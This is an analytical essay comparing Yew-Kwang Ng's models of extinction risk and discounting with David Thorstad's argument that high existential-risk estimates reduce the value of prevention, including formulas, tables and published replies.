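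In the lecture, Ng repeated the distinction between risks we can and can't reduce and used it to set priorities. He thought we could largely leave natural dangers such as asteroids to future generations, since they are rare and our descendants will be better equipped to deal with them. Man-made dangers are more threatening and easier to influence now. He named nuclear war, artificial superintelligence and catastrophic climate change as especially worrying, but concentrated on climate change. He doubted that AI risk should be a current priority, partly because he expected machines with feelings and true motivation to be many centuries away, if they were possible at all.

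Ng compared growth in income per person of 1.5% and 1.4% a year to show how little we would have to give up. After 300 years, the higher rate would make people 87 times as rich as we are, and the lower rate would make them 65 times as rich. He thought it obvious that we should accept slower growth if it made our descendants more likely to exist.

Ng also considered an argument that the hazard rate is high at our stage of development. The galaxy contains billions of stars, yet we see no sign of other civilizations, so perhaps most of them destroy themselves soon after reaching our level of technology. Ng replied that the galaxy is 100,000 light-years across, so few civilizations could have reached us within the lifespan of our species. But the galaxy is billions of years old, and travellers could have set out long before humans existed, which weakens this reply. Still, early self-destruction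 is only one of many possible explanations for why we see no sign of other civilizations.

Ng wrote that if we act responsibly for the next century or two, we can keep the hazard rate small, especially once people live in space and a catastrophe on Earth can no longer kill everyone. He added that this "increases tremendously the expected value" of reducing extinction risk. He thus connected the value of preventing extinction to the hazard rate afterwards, but he did not add that prevention would be worth much less if that rate stayed high.

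His expectation is close to one of the survival curves he had set aside in 1991, but with a dangerous period of a century or two instead of a thousand years. He saw no strong reason then to expect later safety. Settling space provides some reason, but it would not protect us from every danger, and he warns in the lecture that technologies for enhancing our welfare may bring new risks of extinction.

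The value of reducing risk depends heavily on whether he is right. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year for two centuries and 0.001% afterwards (again, these are not Ng's figures). Humanity can then expect to survive for about 82,000 years, and avoiding one percentage point of immediate extinction risk is worth 820 years of present welfare, compared with 10 years if the rate stays at 0.1% forever.

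## Thorstad's argument and how much of it Ng had reached

Preventing extinction today is worth much less if humanity stays in danger afterwards. Ng never drew this implication, but the philosopher David Thorstad built an argument on it. He set out the argument in a working paper for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), and revised it as *High risk, low reward* (2023) for the journal *Philosophy and Public Affairs*.

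Thorstad addresses people who hold two views about existential risks, which are risks of events that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. *Existential risk pessimism* is the view that the risk this century is very high, for example 20%. Ord has put it at one in six by 2100, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19% for extinction. The *astronomical value thesis* is the claim that the best ways available today to reduce existential risk have astronomical value. Thorstad argues that pessimism undermines this thesis. This is surprising because a likely disaster usually deserves more effort than an unlikely one. He grants his opponents' ethical assumptions, including that we should maximize expected value and give future people equal concern.

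### The Simple Model

Thorstad starts from a model that he credits to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human existence is worth the same amount, v, and carries the same risk, r. Every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it. The expected value of the future is then

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth only four times as much as one century if the risk is 20% a century, but 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1%.

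Suppose we can cut this century's risk by a tenth but can't affect later risks. If the risk is 20%, the cut raises the chance of surviving the century by 2 percentage points. Survival is worth 5v (this century plus an expected four more), so the cut is worth 2% of 5v, or 0.1v. If the risk is 2%, the cut adds only 0.2 percentage points, but survival is worth 50v, so the cut is again worth 0.1v. In general, cutting a risk r by a fraction f is worth fr × v/r = fv, whatever the size of r, so removing this century's risk entirely is worth only v, the value of one century of human existence.

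Pessimism lowers the value of an absolute cut in risk. Lowering the risk from r to r − f is worth fv/r, so a cut of one percentage point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%. Pessimism could raise the value of a given effort only if the effort removed a larger *fraction* of the risk when the risk was high. That may sometimes be true, since a large and neglected danger may be easier to reduce, but it needs a separate argument.

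The Simple Model is Ng's constant-hazard model with centuries in place of years. The formulas differ slightly because Thorstad counts a century only if humanity survives to the end of it, while Ng counts every moment. Ng's hazard rate of 0.01% a year is equivalent to 0.995% a century. At that rate, the expected future is 9,950 years on Thorstad's formula and 10,000 on Ng's. The formula for the value of an absolute cut, fv/r, also follows from Ng's model. Thorstad's rate of 20% a century is about 0.22% a year, roughly twice Stern's rate and 22 times Ng's.

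(Thorstad's result also differs from the paradox that Growiec and Prettner describe. Theirs concerns people's incentive to invest in prevention, and his concerns how much prevention is worth.)

Thorstad then tries to rescue the astronomical value thesis by changing the assumptions. If later centuries are worth more than this one, prevention is worth more too, but the increase is much larger for those who think risk is low. When value grows with the square of time, a 10% relative cut in risk is worth 4.5v if the risk is 20% and 49,950v if it is 0.2%. When value grows with the cube of time, the figures are 60.5v and about 75 million v. Like Ng, Thorstad rejects endless exponential growth. He calculates that at 2.1% growth a year, income per person would exceed $10¹⁰⁰ within 11,000 years. His formula for exponential growth gives a finite total only if risk outpaces growth, which is Ng's condition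 that r must be greater than i.

Permanent cuts in risk help less than one might expect. If we lower the risk by a fraction f in every century, the gain is v/r × f/(1 − f). At a risk of 20%, a permanent 10% cut is worth 0.56v and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45v. Ng's climate simulation relies on a permanent cut from 0.04% to 0.03% a year. This would be worth 833 years if welfare did not grow, a large gain because the starting risk is low. Thorstad doubts that we can cut risk permanently, because institutions founded today, or their successors, would have to last for millions of years.

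### The time of perils

Thorstad says the best hope for pessimists is the *time of perils* hypothesis, according to which risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. The idea goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought that civilizations acquire the means to destroy themselves before they learn to control those means.

Suppose the perilous period lasts N centuries, with a risk of r in each, and the risk afterwards is s. (Thorstad uses a different symbol.) A relative cut of f in this century's risk is worth

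fv × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

The term before the plus sign is the gain during the perilous period, which is always less than fv. The term after it is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future. If the risk is 20% in each of two perilous centuries, cutting this century's risk by 10% adds 2 percentage points to the chance of surviving it. Humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving the next century, so the cut adds 1.6 percentage points to the chance of reaching safety. If the later risk is 0.01% a century, a safe future is worth 9,999v, and 1.6% of that is about 160v.

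| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

(The text of Thorstad's draft pairs the figure of 160 with a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula and his table both give 16.)

If the risk never fell, the same cut would be worth 0.1v. The hypothesis can therefore make prevention 1,600 times as valuable, but only if the danger is brief and almost no risk remains afterwards. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has good reason to spend heavily on staying alive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

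Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far so soon. Pessimists think risk is high because technology has become so destructive, but future technology will be more powerful still, which suggests that risk may rise. Some pessimists expect humanity to grow wiser, but Thorstad finds that their accounts lack detail. In a growth model from 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner found that rich societies would, under certain conditions, spend enough on safety to drive risk towards zero. Thorstad counts this among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but objects that in the model risk comes from consumption, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technologies. He adds that real societies may not spend the amount that is optimal in the model. Settling space would protect us from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks this century at only one in ten thousand, and a colony on Mars would offer little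 protection from a hostile superintelligence.

### Background risk

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad applies the same reasoning to measures against a single danger. A programme that prevents pandemics does not reduce other risks, such as nuclear war, and one of these may destroy the future it saves. Thorstad argues that estimates of such programmes' value often ignore this background risk.

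His main example is a 2017 study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to reduce biological risk by 1%. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. Thorstad recalculated the cost per year of life saved, adding the risk from other sources. These are his results for one of the study's three estimates of biological risk:

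| | Total risk of 20% a century | Total risk of 1% a century |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate, ignoring background risk | $31–1,600 | $31–1,600 |
| Biological risk 1% lower in every century | $12,500–625,000 | $30–1,500 |
| Biological risk 1% lower this century only | $60,000–3.1 million | $3,000–150,000 |

Thorstad puts the cost of the best global health programmes at about $100 per year of life. With background risk at 20%, the biosecurity programme looks far worse than that. At 1%, close to Ng's rate, background risk barely changes the estimate for a permanent cut in risk. This is partly a coincidence, because two large differences offset each other. The expected future is a hundred times shorter than the original study assumed, but Thorstad counts the benefit of the cut in about a hundred successive centuries, while the original formula counts it once. The result at Ng's rate therefore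 depends heavily on whether the cut lasts.

Ng's rate also falls in a disputed range in another of Thorstad's calculations. In Tarsney's model of space settlement, spending a million dollars on reducing extinction risk does more good than spending it on global health if the hazard rate is below 0.0135% a year. Thorstad thinks the model has our descendants spreading too fast. He finds that if each new colony needs a thousand years to mature before it sends out settlers, the rate must be below 0.00145%. At Ng's 0.01%, spending the money on extinction risk does more good under Tarsney's assumptions but not Thorstad's.

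### What Ng had and what he lacked

By 1991 Ng had the formula for expected welfare and a survival curve shaped like the time of perils, with a dangerous period lasting ten centuries. He doubted that curve for much the same reason as Thorstad, which is that worse dangers may come later. In 2011 Ng added that risks we can't control make sacrifices for the future less worthwhile. Background risk has the same effect in Thorstad's later paper, though Ng did not use this point to compare ways of reducing risk.

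Ng and Thorstad also both discount future welfare only because it may never exist. Thorstad suggests that critics of longtermism who now discount the future simply for being distant could instead discount it for extinction risk, if they are pessimistic about that risk. Ng thought the resulting discount rate was tiny.

In 1991 Ng mentioned reducing extinction risk only in passing, when discussing infinite welfare, and did not put a value on such a reduction. He also did not consider what would follow if the risk were very high, or question whether preventing extinction deserves priority over other causes. In his 2018 lecture he gave preventing extinction the highest priority.

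Ng's figures support that priority less than one might expect. His 0.01% a year is about 1% a century, the least favourable of the three later risks in Thorstad's table. If two perilous centuries gave way to Ng's hazard rate, a 10% cut in a 20% risk would be worth about 160 years of present welfare, which is a great deal but far from astronomical. For the cut to be worth 160 centuries, the later rate would have to be about one in a million a year, a hundred times lower than Ng's guess. Ng did treat 0.01% as an upper limit in 2011, and he expected welfare to grow, either of which would make the cut worth more.

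Thorstad addresses in a footnote the question that occupied Ng in 1991, whether the future might have infinite value. One of his answers, that we could only ever reach a finite amount of space, resembles Ng's.

Thorstad doesn't cite Ng in any of the three papers, and there is no evidence that Ng influenced him. Ng gave his 2018 lecture at the Global Priorities Institute, which later published Thorstad's working papers, but this shows only that both had ties to the institute. Thorstad got the model from Ord and Adamczewski, and climate economists were already discounting for extinction, so he could easily have reached his conclusions without Ng's 1991 article.

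### Replies to Thorstad

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that humanity faces some risks only once. The risk of nuclear war lasts as long as the weapons exist, but the danger from superintelligent AI may be over if we survive its arrival. Treating the AI risk as a yearly hazard exaggerates the chance that it will eventually kill us.

This is a good reason to expect risk to fall, and Thorstad's three candidates don't include it. How much it matters depends on the risk that remains. Suppose this century's risk is 20%, but most of it comes from a single transition and the risk in every later century is 5%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 0.4v, which is four times as much as in the Simple Model but still modest. If the risk in every later century is only 0.01%, the same cut is worth 200v. A long series of new technologies,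 each with its own dangerous transition, would be much like a constant hazard.

Uncertainty about future risk is a more serious problem for Thorstad. An improbable hypothesis can still account for most of an expected value, so the time of perils hypothesis could matter even if it is "probably false", as he said in 2022, or "not well supported", as he wrote in the later article. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance to a permanent risk of 20% and a 10% chance to two perilous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01%. On Thorstad's figures, a 10% cut is then worth 16v, or 160 times as much as if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. With only a 1% chance of the safer future, the cut is still worth 1.7v. To defeat the astronomical value thesis, Thorstad would have to show that lasting safety is very unlikely, which is much harder than finding gaps in the arguments that safety will last.

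Thorstad discusses model uncertainty in *Three mistakes* but draws a different lesson from it. If earlier estimates missed several important factors, there are probably others that nobody has noticed, and we may not know how valuable prevention is. That is a reason to be less confident in any estimate, including his own low ones.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* takes the point about uncertainty much further. Suppose there is a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible, and a 10% chance that nothing else kills us before we get there. Prevention is then still a hundredth as valuable as it would be if safety were guaranteed, and that reduction hardly matters if the future could contain 10⁵² people. The argument requires trusting expected values that come almost entirely from improbable futures. The post even treats the expected value of the future as infinite, because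 there is some chance that infinite value is possible. That brings back the dilemma Ng tried to escape in 1991, in which no finite gain can justify any risk of extinction.

The same post argues that even a short-lived civilization could create enormous value, for example by running vast numbers of happy digital minds. The argument doesn't require risk to fall. If every century after this one were a million times as valuable as the present one, a 10% cut in a constant 20% risk would be worth 80,000v. Thorstad's models have value growing steadily, so they don't cover such a sudden jump. Neither do Ng's, but he speculated in 1991 that genetic engineering might one day make people a million times happier. A jump that came only after many dangerous centuries would add much less.

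*Extinction risk and longtermism* also cites Ng against Thorstad. Ng considers Stern's hazard rate at least ten times too high, and the paper argues that anyone who finds both estimates equally credible should end up much closer to Ng's. Lowering the rate this way makes an absolute cut in risk about ten times as valuable, but on the Simple Model the value of a relative cut stays the same. The argument also concedes Thorstad's main point, since a person who adopts Ng's rate has given up pessimism.

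A related objection is that many existential catastrophes would leave survivors. Nuclear war might destroy civilization without killing everyone, and our actions could still affect those who remained. Ord's one-in-six estimate includes such outcomes, so it overstates the risk of extinction alone. For simplicity, Thorstad treats every catastrophe as extinction, and he doubts that a more detailed model would make prevention more important.

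The largest gap in Thorstad's case concerns advanced AI. If a well-intentioned superintelligence gained lasting control, it might suppress every other existential risk and so end the time of perils. Thorstad mentions this possibility in a footnote and sets it aside as too complicated for one paper. Yet many pessimists think AI is a large part of today's risk, and on their view the same technology could make later centuries safe. *Extinction risk and longtermism* acknowledges that the protection would have to be permanent, but considers a 5–10% chance that something will secure our long-term survival reasonable.

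A commenter on *Contra Thorstad* points out that relying on AI in this way changes the case for reducing existential risk. The original case required only a dangerous technology and a large future population. The new case also requires a technology powerful enough to remove all the other dangers, so it will not persuade people who don't believe in superintelligence.
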